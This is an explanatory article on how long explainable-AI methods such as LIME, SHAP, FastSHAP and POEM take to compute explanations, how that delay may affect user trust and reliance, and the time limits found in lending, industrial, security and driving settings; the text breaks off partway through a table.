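# Explanation run time in explainable AI: its effect on user trust and its treatment in regulation

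## What explanation run time is, and why it might affect trust

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that develops methods for making the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Many of these methods run only after the model has produced its output, and they can take anywhere from milliseconds to hours. Explanation run time is the time a computer needs to produce an explanation once the input and the model's output are available. Engineers treat it as a resource the system uses, like memory or electricity. It could also affect how much people trust the system, and it is relevant to laws that give people a right to reasons by a certain date.

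### One refused loan, by the clock

Refused loans are a common example in explainable AI. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, use one to show why a person might demand reasons from a machine. Suppose a woman applies for a car loan on her bank's website and a refusal appears two seconds later. Those two seconds are the response latency, the time between a user's request and the system's answer, whether or not an explanation comes with it.

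The bank's model is too complex for anyone to find the reasons for a refusal by inspecting it, so the bank runs a separate program to work out which facts about the applicant pushed the model towards refusal. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation, meaning one that a separate procedure computes after the model has produced its output. The explanation run time is the time this program takes, which here is 40 seconds.

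Then the result sits in a queue. On Wednesday a clerk turns it into a readable letter, which reaches the applicant at nine on Thursday morning. Explanation delay is the whole wait between seeing the output (or asking why) and receiving the explanation, including run time, queues and human handling. In this example the delay is 69 hours, of which computing takes up roughly one part in six thousand.

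She reads the letter in a few minutes and sees that the bank has mistakenly counted a debt she paid off last year. But the dealer had agreed to hold the car only until Wednesday evening, the night before the letter came. Her decision window, the time during which a person can still change the outcome, had already closed. A shorter queue might have helped her, but a faster program would not have.

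If a loan officer instead has to confirm each refusal before it goes out, at about a minute per file, the same 40-second program uses up two thirds of the officer's decision window. Whether a run time is long depends a great deal on how much time the person receiving the explanation has to decide.

The letter is most likely based on a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each input feature's contribution to the output. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) surveyed 97 papers that tested explanations on people and found that feature-based explanations were the most common type. If the model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 20 percent and this applicant's at 62 percent, an attribution might divide the 42-point gap into 25 points for the old debt, 20 for a missed payment, and minus 3 for a long time in the same job.

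Computing those scores can take a lot of work. The widely used method LIME builds a new small model for every case it explains, and Saeed and Omlin note that this becomes a problem when there are very many cases. Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing credit among players, require every combination of features. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten features give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Practical tools use shortcuts, such as an amortised explainer, which is a model trained in advance to predict explanations so that each new one needs little computation. Any shortcut risks reducing fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did.

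### Trust, reliance, and why more is not always better

Whether a quicker explanation would make people trust the bank's model more depends on what one measures. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue for distinguishing trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, a person's belief that the system is dependable when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. One measure of reliance is "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. If a loan officer first values a used car at $10,000, the model's estimate is $14,000, and the officer settles on $13,000, the weight of advice is 3,000 divided by 4,000, or 0.75.

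Researchers have often used "trust" to mean both an attitude and a behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of Lai and Tan, who reported in 2019 that explanations raised people's trust in a system for spotting fake hotel reviews. Lai and Tan measured how often people followed the system's advice. In the same year, Cheng and colleagues reported that different ways of explaining a university-admissions algorithm did not change trust, which they measured with a survey scale. Because the two studies measured different things, their findings may not conflict.

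Questionnaires and measures of behaviour cannot reliably substitute for each other. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) notes several studies in which questionnaire answers did not match behaviour. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) prefers reliance as the measure of calibrated trust, but also keeps the questionnaire, reasonably arguing that it is undesirable for people to use a tool they distrust.

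Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with a system's actual reliability, matters more than high trust. If a model makes 100 recommendations to approve or refuse loans, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, a somewhat wary loan officer might follow 76 of the right ones and overrule 12 of the wrong ones, making 88 correct decisions. The bank then installs a faster explainer. The officer likes it, reports more trust in the system on a questionnaire, and now follows all 80 right recommendations but overrules only 2 of the wrong ones. The officer's trust and reliance have both risen, but only 82 decisions are now correct, six fewer than before.

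*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The officer ended up with four fewer cases of under-reliance but ten more of overreliance. So a delay that lowers trust is not necessarily bad, and some designers deliberately add small pauses to push people to think before they accept an answer. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) discusses this as "positive friction".

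Across the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, even the presence of an explanation had mixed effects on trust. The timing of an explanation is therefore unlikely to have a more consistent effect.

### Three routes from delay to trust

A slow response can look like a fault, or it can simply lose the person's attention. Interface designers have worried about this since at least 1968, when Robert Miller argued from ordinary conversation that a silence of more than about four seconds breaks the thread between two speakers. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen later popularised three limits:

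- **About 0.1 second:** the result feels instantaneous, as if the user had caused it directly.
- **About 1 second:** the user notices the delay but keeps their train of thought.
- **About 10 seconds:** attention starts to drift, and people want to do something else while they wait.

These limits are rough guides from older interface research. Tan and colleagues treat the 1-second and 10-second figures as approximate regions where the experience of waiting changes. The shortest limit is also approximate. In a 2017 experiment on mouse-based interaction, recounted in Web Performance Calendar, Forch and colleagues found that people began to notice lag at anywhere from 34 to 137 milliseconds, with a mean of 65. In another Web Performance Calendar article, a writer sceptical of how much science supports such numbers traced the citations in web-speed research and found that Miller and Nielsen were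 cited far more than anyone else. Nielsen stands by the limits, arguing on the site UX Tigers that they don't change because the human brain doesn't. That may be true of perception, but it is less convincing for patience, which depends on what people are used to. Tan and colleagues cite work on web search, where users expect near-instant results and notice anything slower than about a second.

For explanations, the guidelines apply to someone waiting at a screen, like the loan officer, and are of little use for a letter that takes three days. They are also about attention, and for lost attention to become lost trust, the user must infer something about the cause of the wait. People do draw such inferences about each other. In a 2013 study by Critcher and colleagues, participants read about two people who each found a wallet full of cash and kept it, and they judged the one who decided slowly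 to be less dishonest. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) attributes this result to slowness coming across as doubt. Apparent doubt made the person who kept the wallet look better, but it would be unlikely to improve how people see a credit model.

The rival expectation is that users will take a wait as a sign of effort. People tend to judge a thing to be better when they believe more effort went into it, a tendency psychologists call the effort heuristic. In 2004, Justin Kruger and colleagues tested this by showing participants the same poem and telling some that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18 hours. The 18-hour group liked the poem more and thought a magazine should pay more for it. In a second experiment, with two paintings said to have taken 4 and 26 hours, people tended to prefer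 whichever one they believed had taken longer, and self-described art experts did so as much as novices. In a third, with pictures of medieval arms and armour, stated effort influenced judgments more when the image was blurry and quality was harder to judge.

The blurry armour is the most suggestive part for explainable AI. An applicant who receives a feature attribution has almost no way to check it, so, if the heuristic carries over, a wait ought to weigh heavily with her. But there are several reasons to be careful:

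- When Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the poem and painting experiments, they got mixed results.
- Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that what people infer from effort shifts with the theory in their heads at the time, such as "good art takes effort" or "good art takes talent".
- Kruger's participants read about somebody else's hours. They did no waiting themselves.

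It is also unclear whether people are impressed by effort when a machine makes it. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people count effort in favour of an answer only when the task seems hard, and that they assume prediction is easy for an algorithm. In their experiments, people trusted slow algorithmic predictions less. Tan and colleagues, however, found that people rated a chatbot's quickest answers as less thoughtful. A slow explanation could therefore raise or lower trust, depending on whether people think *explaining* a decision is hard or easy for a computer.

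A third route runs through usefulness, and it doesn't depend on how anybody feels about the wait. An explanation that arrives after the decision cannot inform it. Saeed and Omlin make the point briefly: some explanations have to come promptly so that the user can react to the decision. They add that reading takes time as well. Someone running an industrial plant needs to grasp an explanation quickly, while a scientist may happily spend a long time on one. (The topic has had little attention. Of the 58 papers that Saeed and Omlin reviewed, they cite two on time constraints.)

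When an explanation arrives after the user has moved on, the delay can keep the user's trust from adjusting. Suppose the explanation would have shown the loan officer that the model had counted a debt twice, but it appears after the officer has moved on to the next file. The officer will trust the model as much as before. Users who repeatedly get explanations too late might also stop reading them, though this is a guess.

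These effects can occur together and can work in opposite directions. A 15-second wait might suggest careful work to one user and a frozen screen to another, leaving the average rating almost unchanged. An experiment that finds no overall effect of delay therefore doesn't rule out effects on individual users.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Run time measurements are the firmest evidence available, but also the narrowest. A benchmark can show how many seconds a method took on a given machine with a given model, and whether that would fit within a given decision window, but not whether anyone noticed or minded the wait.

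Estimates of the decision window, the time a clinician or plant operator has to make a choice, come from accounts of workplace practice. These accounts record what people say they need, which is not always what changes their behaviour, and a requirement from one workplace may not apply in another.

Only an experiment that randomly assigns people to different waits can show that the wait itself changed trust or reliance. If the experiment delays a system's whole answer, it tests response latency. Applying the result to explanation delay requires an extra assumption, because a person waiting for an explanation may already have the answer. The choice of participants also matters, because novices may respond to a wait differently from a busy loan officer. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

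Legal texts can set out what an organisation must do for people and by when. A response deadline is the legal time limit for giving a person information or reasons, and it is separate from any limit on computation. A bank could run a program all weekend and still meet the deadline, or miss it by posting the letter late, however fast the program was. A deadline is also not evidence about trust, because lawmakers can set one without considering how waiting affects people.

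## Measured run times: how long explanations take to compute

Run times for explanations can differ by a factor of more than 20,000, even on the same machine and model. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, timed eight methods on image classifiers. The fastest took about 2 milliseconds per image and the slowest 65 seconds. Most of that gap comes from how many times each method has to run the model.

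### How many times each method runs the model

Gradient methods are usually the fastest. A neural network computes its output in a forward pass through its layers. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each input changed very slightly. One backward pass covers every input, whether there are 20 or 150,000.

GradCAM, which highlights the regions of an image that mattered most, needs roughly one forward and one backward pass through the network. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad take longer because they average many gradients. Integrated Gradients computes them at steps along a path from a blank input to the real one, and SmoothGrad computes them on noisy copies of the input. All of these methods need access to the network's internals, and they don't work on decision trees, whose output changes in jumps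 and so has no useful gradient.

LIME only needs to be able to run the model. To explain a refused loan, it might make 1,000 altered copies of the application and run the model on each one. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. Each applicant's explanation therefore takes 1,000 runs of the bank's model plus a small regression.

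Shapley values cost more because they measure what a feature adds to every combination of the other features. With *n* features, the score for feature *i* is:

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ] ÷ C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S of the other features. v(S) is the model's average output when it has only the features in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of those subsets with the same size as S. The formula averages the feature's contribution within each subset size and then averages across the sizes.

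Take the refused applicant from the previous section, and suppose the model uses only three features. Its average output for each subset is:

| Features the model has | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Old debt | 40% |
| Missed payment | 35% |
| Time in job | 17% |
| Old debt, missed payment | 65% |
| Old debt, time in job | 37% |
| Missed payment, time in job | 32% |
| All three | 62% |

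The old debt adds 20 points on its own, 30 when the model already has the missed payment, 20 when it already has the time in the job, and 30 when it has both. The averages by subset size are 20, 25 and 30, and their average, 25, is the old debt's score. The same steps give the other two scores from the previous section, 20 for the missed payment and −3 for the time in the job.

Filling in the table takes much longer than the arithmetic that follows, because most models can't run with a feature missing. The usual workaround is to fill the gap with values from other people's records, called background rows, and average the outputs. With 100 background rows, each line of the table takes 100 runs of the model.

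### Twenty features, in seconds

For 20 features, an exact calculation with 100 background rows for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets takes about 105 million model runs. Practical tools sample the subsets instead. The popular tool KernelSHAP draws subsets at random and uses weighted regression to find the scores that best fit the model's outputs. On three datasets with between 12 and 96 features, Jethani and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations to match the accuracy of their own method. Sampling 2,000 subsets is therefore reasonable for 20 features, and with 100 background rows per subset it takes 200,000 model runs.

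How long that takes depends on the model. Of the two illustrative speeds below, a small decision-tree model scoring records in bulk might run at the faster, and a larger neural network at the slower.

| Method | Runs of the model | At 100,000 runs a second | At 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 104,857,600 | 17 minutes | 29 hours |
| Sampled Shapley values | 200,000 | 2 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
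| LIME with 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 0.01 seconds | 1 second |

A loan officer who spends a minute on each file could easily use the sampled explanation from the faster model. The slower model's explanation would not appear until the officer had moved on by three files.

Sampled scores are also only estimates. Their typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. In the three-feature example, if each draw gives the model its features one at a time in random order, the old debt adds 20 points in half of the orders and 30 in the other half. A single draw therefore always misses the true score of 25 by 5 points. The typical error after averaging *m* draws is 5/√m, which is 1 point with 25 draws, half a point with 100, and a quarter of a point with 400. The explanation that took 3 minutes 20 seconds would take over 13 minutes at half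 the error.

Smarter sampling still follows this rule but starts from a smaller error. When Jethani and colleagues paired each random subset of features with its complement (the remaining features), KernelSHAP reached the same accuracy in 250 to 1,000 evaluations.

### What the timings show

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, describe in unusual detail how much computation their explanations required. To test whether LIME and SHAP, a family of tools based on Shapley values, recover the true relationships in a dataset, they simulated 81 datasets with 10 to 30 features each and trained 22 models on every one. For each model, they explained 100 cases and six altered versions of each case, for a total of about 1.25 million explanations per method.

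The explanations ran on a server with 80 processor cores and 256 GB of memory. A SHAP explanation took about 30 seconds on average for one group of models and about 90 seconds for a more varied group. A LIME explanation took about 0.1 seconds. With up to 30 processes running in parallel, all the SHAP explanations took about 27.6 days and all the LIME explanations took a little over an hour. A single process would have needed more than two years for the SHAP explanations.

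SHAP was therefore 300 to 900 times slower than LIME, which roughly matches the difference in how many times each method runs the model. LIME's standard setting in the study was 1,000 altered copies, while SHAP used 500 background rows. If SHAP sampled about 2,000 subsets, each explanation needed about a million runs, a thousand times as many as LIME.

SHAP took longer than LIME, but on average it was better at recovering whether a feature raised or lowered the outcome. This test measures agreement with the data rather than fidelity to the model. When Wang and colleagues quadrupled the background rows to 2,000, however, they found no significant change in agreement. At least for this purpose, much of the computing in a slow explanation may be wasted.

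The image timings from Jethani and colleagues allow a more direct comparison of speed and fidelity. The researchers ran the methods on 8 cores of an Intel Xeon processor and one NVIDIA V100 graphics card. For the Shapley sampling methods, they divided each image into 196 patches, which have about 10⁵⁹ subsets, too many to compute the exact Shapley values for comparison.

Instead, they trained a second classifier to cope with missing parts of an image and used it to test whether the parts each method ranked highest mattered. If the ranking is good, removing the top-ranked parts first should quickly change the classification, giving a low removal score. Keeping only the top-ranked parts should quickly restore the original classification, giving a high keeping score. The table shows results for Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, with times averaged over 1,000 images.

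| Method | Time per image | Removal score (lower is better) | Keeping score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 2.4 milliseconds | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| GradCAM | 18 milliseconds | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 55 milliseconds | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 63 milliseconds | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.36 seconds | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 35 seconds | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 seconds | 0.68 | 0.77 |

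Slower methods were not reliably more faithful. KernelSHAP took the longest and did poorly on removal, probably because it ran with the default sample size, which is small for 196 patches. KernelSHAP-S, a variant that uses a trained model to stand in for missing patches, had the best keeping score but took almost 15,000 times as long as FastSHAP. Jethani and colleagues developed FastSHAP themselves, which is a reason for some caution about the size of its lead. The same concern doesn't apply to GradCAM, which also did well, because it wasn't their method.

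On small tables of data, exact values are available and the trade-off is easier to see. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient XAI Techniques*, compared three ways of estimating Shapley values on census records with 13 features:

| Method | Time per explanation | Error against exact values |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP with 4,000 permutations | 0.99 seconds | 0.0021 |
| SHEAR | 0.014 seconds | 0.0019 |
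| CoRTX | 0.00015 seconds | 0.007 |

SHEAR still computes each explanation separately but chooses its feature combinations more carefully. It was 70 times faster than SHAP, with slightly less error. CoRTX, an amortised explainer, was about 90 times faster than SHEAR, but its error was more than three times as large. An error of 0.007 could swap two features with nearly equal scores but would rarely hide a dominant one, so whether it matters depends on how the explanation is used.

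### Ways to cut the wait, and what they cost

The structure of some models makes exact Shapley values quick to compute. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) points out that for a linear model, each score is the feature's weight times its value if missing features count as zero. Explaining a prediction based on twenty features then takes twenty multiplications.

Decision trees allow a shortcut because each path tests only a few features. An algorithm can follow all the feature subsets down the branches together instead of running the model on each one. The work grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, that is 400,000 small steps, which an ordinary processor can finish in well under a second.

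These shortcuts give up generality. The tree algorithm doesn't work for neural networks, and its scores are exact only under its own way of handling missing features. Jethani and colleagues make a similar criticism of model-specific methods in general. Still, the tree algorithm is probably the best option for a bank whose credit model consists of decision trees, and much of the worry about slow Shapley values doesn't apply there.

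Amortised explainers work with more kinds of model but need training first. The obvious way to train one would be to compute a large set of Shapley values and have a network learn to predict them, but that would take too long. FastSHAP avoids it with a trick:

1. Pick a random case and a random subset of its features.
2. Have the explainer network produce a score for every feature.
3. Add up the scores of the features in the subset, and compare the total with how much the model's output actually changes when it has those features.
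4. Adjust the explainer to shrink the difference, and repeat with new cases and subsets.

Jethani and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the scores that minimise a suitably weighted version of this difference are exactly the Shapley values, though in practice explainers only approximate them.

Training FastSHAP took 2.4 hours for Imagenette and 11.6 hours for CIFAR-10, a larger set of small images. Compared with KernelSHAP, it made up that time after about 135 explanations on Imagenette and about 1,500 on CIFAR-10. GradCAM takes only 18 to 23 milliseconds per image, so FastSHAP needed more than half a million explanations on Imagenette and about two million on CIFAR-10 to make up its training time against that method. A hospital that explains a few hundred scans a week would take decades to reach even the lower figure, though it might still choose FastSHAP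 for better explanations.

The loss of fidelity is harder to measure. Chuang and colleagues warn that an amortised explainer may be less accurate because it learns the general pattern of explanations instead of working through each case. This matters most for unusual cases. An applicant with unusual finances could receive an explanation that fits similar applicants better than it fits her, and an average error score wouldn't reveal the problem. The explainer also needs retraining when the bank changes its model, or it will keep explaining the old one.

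Another approach is to compute explanations in advance. *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (Russo, Metta and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for image classifiers, the Prefetched Offline Explanation Model (POEM). It builds on an older method, ABELE, which creates many variations of an image, runs the classifier on them, and trains a small decision tree to imitate the classifier on similar images. ABELE then uses the tree to generate example images, some that the classifier puts in the same class as the original and some in a different class. ABELE's average run time was between 230 and 335 seconds per image.

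POEM runs ABELE in advance on up to 5,000 images and stores the trees. When a new image arrives, POEM searches for the nearest stored image that meets three conditions:

- The classifier assigns both images to the same class.
- The new image falls inside the neighbourhood of the stored one.
- Both images follow the same branch of the stored tree.

If there is a match, POEM reuses the tree and only has to generate the example images. If there isn't, it runs ABELE from scratch and stores the result for next time. Russo and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and handwritten letters, with two kinds of classifier. These are some of the averages:

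| Images and classifier | Matches found | POEM | ABELE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, random forest | 98.0% | 17 seconds | 301 seconds |
| Digits, neural network | 95.8% | 15 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Clothing, neural network | 99.4% | 13 seconds | 282 seconds |
| Letters, random forest | 72.9% | 35 seconds | 334 seconds |
| Letters, neural network | 72.2% | 51 seconds | 299 seconds |

Russo and colleagues report time savings of 83 to 96.5 percent across all their tests. They don't say what hardware they used, so the percentages are more informative than the times in seconds.

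The reported times for letters look too low, though. With the neural network, about 28 percent of the letters had no match. If each of those took ABELE's usual 299 seconds, they alone would contribute 83 seconds to the average, yet the reported average is 51. The published times probably leave out most of the time spent on failed searches. If 51 seconds is the average for successful matches, the true average would be about two minutes. That is still less than half of ABELE's time, but a much smaller gain than the table shows, and users whose images have no match still wait about five minutes.

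Computing the explanations in advance also takes a long time. At ABELE's average speed for digits with the neural network, one process would take about 13 days to produce 5,000 stored explanations. However, a store of only 500 gave matches for 88 percent of digits, compared with 95.8 percent for the full 5,000.

There is little evidence on the quality of the explanations. Russo and colleagues removed pixels in the order that POEM ranked them, for 100 images of each digit, and the classifier's confidence dropped steeply, as it should. They also show examples that they consider more varied and informative than ABELE's. They leave user tests to future work. They give self-driving cars and high-frequency trading as examples of where fast explanations matter, but 13 seconds would be far too slow for either.

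### Large language models

Sampling methods become very slow with large language models because each run of the model takes a lot of computation. Testing 2,000 subsets of the words in a prompt means running the model 2,000 times. One alternative is to read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. How long this takes depends heavily on what one wants to find out.

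A probe is a small classifier that uses some of a model's activations to detect one particular thing, such as whether a request is about weapons. It can run while the model produces its answer. A model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations for each token (a word or piece of a word). A simple linear probe that reads 8,192 activations adds about 16,000 operations, or one part in nearly nine million, so users would not notice the delay.

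Circuit tracing is used to try to identify which internal components of a model influenced which others as it produced a particular answer. In one approach, researchers train a more readable replacement for parts of the model, then run a backward pass from each component in the trace to find what influenced it. A trace with 1,000 components needs 1,000 backward passes, and each takes about as long as running the model on the prompt, or longer. If running the model takes a tenth of a second, the passes take at least 100 seconds when done one after another. A researcher then has to interpret the resulting diagram, which can take much longer than the computation.

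These estimates come from counting operations, and real systems will differ, but the gap is so large that better engineering is unlikely to close it. The probe is fast because someone decided in advance what to look for and trained it on examples. It can't explain an answer that went wrong for a reason nobody had thought of, which is when an investigator would want a circuit trace.

### How researchers score speed

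*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) reviewed 362 sources that propose ways to score explanations without human participants, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Only one group, execution time, measures efficiency, while 18 directly measure fidelity.

Researchers still pay attention to speed. The execution-time group draws on 34 sources, while the median group has 5. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that efficiency has few metrics because it is easy to measure. This seems right, since anyone can time a program. Fidelity needs many metrics because researchers disagree on how to measure it.

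The times are harder to compare because most researchers record how long an explanation takes for a fixed input, model and dataset on specified hardware. The SHAP figures above range from one second for a census record to 65 seconds for a photograph, so a statement like "SHAP takes 30 seconds" means little without those details. Some researchers instead calculate how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. This makes it easier to compare methods across machines, but a hospital or bank can't use it to work out how long its staff will wait.

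Dembinsky and colleagues also found that few metrics of any kind have a clear threshold for what counts as good. Researchers can therefore show that 13 seconds is better than 282 without having to show that 13 seconds is fast enough.

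## Evidence from practice: when a slow explanation will do and when it comes too late

Whether a 13-second explanation is fast enough depends on what the person waiting for it has to do next. For an explanation to inform a decision, four steps have to fit inside the decision window:

run time + delivery + reading + acting ≤ decision window

In a hypothetical chemical plant, an alarm gives the operator 60 seconds to override an automatic shutdown. If the explanation reaches the operator's screen instantly, and the operator needs 15 seconds to read it and 20 to act on it, 25 seconds remain for computing it. A method that takes 90 seconds would deliver its explanation half a minute after the shutdown. The same method would suit an engineer who wants to know why the plant's model misclassified 200 past cases, because those explanations would take five hours to compute and could run overnight.

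What researchers have written about such limits is mostly expert judgement, with a few case reports, and they did not measure trust.

Much of the judgement is also about how long an explanation takes to read, not how long it takes to compute. Saeed and Omlin's contrast between plant operators and scientists, which comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), is about reading time. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) adds that an imminent disaster calls for a simple explanation, while a loan procedure leaves time for a fuller one. It also criticises the lack of real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

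*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reported how quickly people responded when using explanations of varying complexity. Its results suggest that designers should worry more about length and new concepts than about repeated variables. Participants had no time limit, and the researchers expect that a limit would turn slower responses into more mistakes.

A designer who can't speed up the computation may therefore be able to shorten the text instead. At the plant, a one-line explanation that takes 5 seconds to read would leave 35 seconds for computing, which is enough for a 30-second method but still not for the 90-second one.

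### Work that can wait

Developers who are debugging a model can usually wait, because the cases they want to understand have already happened. The main drawback of waiting is that a faulty model may stay in use longer.

Some malware makes infected computers generate large numbers of domain names and try them one by one until they reach the one that the attacker has registered. Classifiers can tell these names from harmless ones with more than 99.8 percent accuracy. In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) computed explanations for the classifications of about 1.2 million domain names, grouped similar explanations and went through the groups by hand.

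Drichel and Meyer found five biases in the classifiers, including a tendency to treat "www." as a sign that a domain name was harmless. When they added "www." to malicious names that the classifiers had caught, 74 percent of them went undetected. A few hours of computing hardly matter for a discovery like this.

Auditors can often wait even longer. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space*, describe a system that checks card payments for fraud at a European retail bank. For audits, they recommend a weekly extraction, with no time limit, of if-then rules that approximate the whole model.

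Waiting for the next audit can still harm customers. At the reported volumes and error rates, the system flags about 3,900 payments a day, of which about 1,100 are legitimate. If a new fault started blocking customers the day after an audit, it could continue for most of a week before the next audit revealed it. The bank could shorten this delay by auditing every day, even with a program that takes several hours to run.

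For scientists, the main drawback of a slow explanation is that it limits follow-up questions. Someone looking for patterns in a large set of genetic measurements may have days to study what a model has found, so they can wait overnight for an explanation. But at that speed they can ask only about one new question a day, while a method that takes a minute would let them ask dozens.

Accident investigators need detail more than speed. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. To diagnose a crash, engineers would need a detailed account of everything that went into the car's decision. The driver, who may still be able to prevent the crash, only needs to know that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist.

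*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) discusses a harder case, the "Molly problem". An empty self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and there are no witnesses. Investigators would have to work out from the car's records whether it had made a mistake. They could take weeks, but her family would be waiting for an answer, and other cars with the same software might still be on the road.

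An explanation can be computed weeks after an event, as long as the event was recorded when it happened. *IoXT* (2026), which is about connected devices, proposes that a device keep a compact record of each event, including its time, inputs and software version. The record can refer to a fuller explanation without containing it. With a good enough record, an investigator could run a slow method later, so a car wouldn't need to compute detailed explanations as it drives. If the incident is still under way, however, the time it takes to reconstruct an explanation matters, and *IoXT* proposes measuring it from the moment somebody asks for the explanation.

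### The workflow test

Many tasks allow less time than an overnight job but more than a one-minute alarm. For security analysts, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) propose in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* that a method is efficient if it provides explanations "without delaying the typical workflow of an expert". They set no time limit because workflows differ from task to task.

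They do give LEMNA as an example of a method that fails. Other researchers designed it specifically for security, but it needed about one hour to explain the classification of a single Android app with 530,000 features. An analyst inspecting malware can't easily work around that delay.

Warnecke and colleagues add that an analyst may want explanations for a whole class of files. Their data for this classifier included 1,260 malicious apps. The table shows the average time they report for explaining one app on an ordinary processor, and how long all 1,260 would take at that rate.

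| Method | Average per app | All 1,260 malicious apps |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.013 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 seconds | 14 minutes |
| LIME | 0.74 seconds | 16 minutes |
| SHAP | 4.5 seconds | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| LEMNA | 11.5 minutes | 10 days |

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the network from output to input, could explain the whole class in less time than LEMNA took to explain one average app. LEMNA's extra time also gave no better results, since only layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients identified features in these apps whose removal had a real effect on the classifier's output.

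Warnecke and colleagues point out that in security, an attacker could also submit inputs designed to slow the explanation down. Since LEMNA's run time grows with the size of the input, padding an app with useless code might be enough. Explanations could therefore take longer during an attack than analysts are used to.

Drichel and Meyer later applied the same test to 20 methods for explaining their domain-name classifiers and judged all of them fast enough, at about 0.0002 to 0.01 seconds per explanation. The methods passed easily because they all read the network's internals directly and a domain name has at most 253 characters. In both studies, the researchers used their own judgment of what would delay an expert and did not time analysts at work. An analyst who can open another file during a ten-minute wait may not lose much time.

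### When offline work becomes urgent

Even an offline task can take too long if there are enough cases. At 0.01 seconds each, explaining 1.2 million domain names takes a little over three hours. At 90 seconds each, the run time of the invented method at the chemical plant, the same job would take more than three years on one processor. A hundred processors would cut that to about 12 days, but they would add to the expense.

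A slow method is a bigger problem when cases keep arriving. One processor running a 90-second method can explain 960 cases a day. If 1,000 arrive every day, the backlog grows by 40 a day, and after a month a new case waits 30 hours. A benchmark of run time would miss this wait because each explanation still takes 90 seconds to run.

Mestre and colleagues give the bank's fraud detection system 200 milliseconds to process each payment, including the explanation, and recommend a SHAP method for decision trees that takes less than 50 milliseconds. These times are typical figures for each method and don't come from tests on the bank's system. But nobody has to read the explanation before a payment goes through, so the bank could approve or block the payment first and compute the explanation afterwards. The number of payments is a harder constraint. At 50 milliseconds each, explaining 4.2 million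 payments a day would take 58 hours of computing, so the bank would need three processors. At 90 seconds each, it would need more than 4,000 processors.

### When somebody has to act

An operator who waits for an explanation can lose the chance to intervene, even where the law requires that a person be able to. Once the plant has shut down, the operator can only find out whether the shutdown was a mistake. Security analysts have a similar problem during a live attack because the intruder keeps moving while they wait. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists the extra computing load during live investigations among the most persistent barriers to using explanations. A faster method would not fix the others, which are poor integration with analysts' tools and explanations that don't match the concepts analysts use.

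Some systems act too quickly for a person to read an explanation and respond, so the rule's reading and acting terms don't apply to them. In mobile networks, for example, software adjusts the radio equipment in cycles of about 10 to 100 milliseconds. *XAI-on-RAN* (2025) adds up the time for the model's output, the explanation and communication, and aims to keep the explanation's share far below the length of a cycle. A slow explanation could delay the network itself. If one forward and backward pass through the model took 2 milliseconds, a method that needed 50 passes in a row would take 100 milliseconds, the whole of the longest cycle.

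Driving involves nearly the whole range of time limits. Atakishiyev and colleagues propose four bands:

| Type of explanation | Time allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | Milliseconds | Why the car braked for a sudden obstacle |
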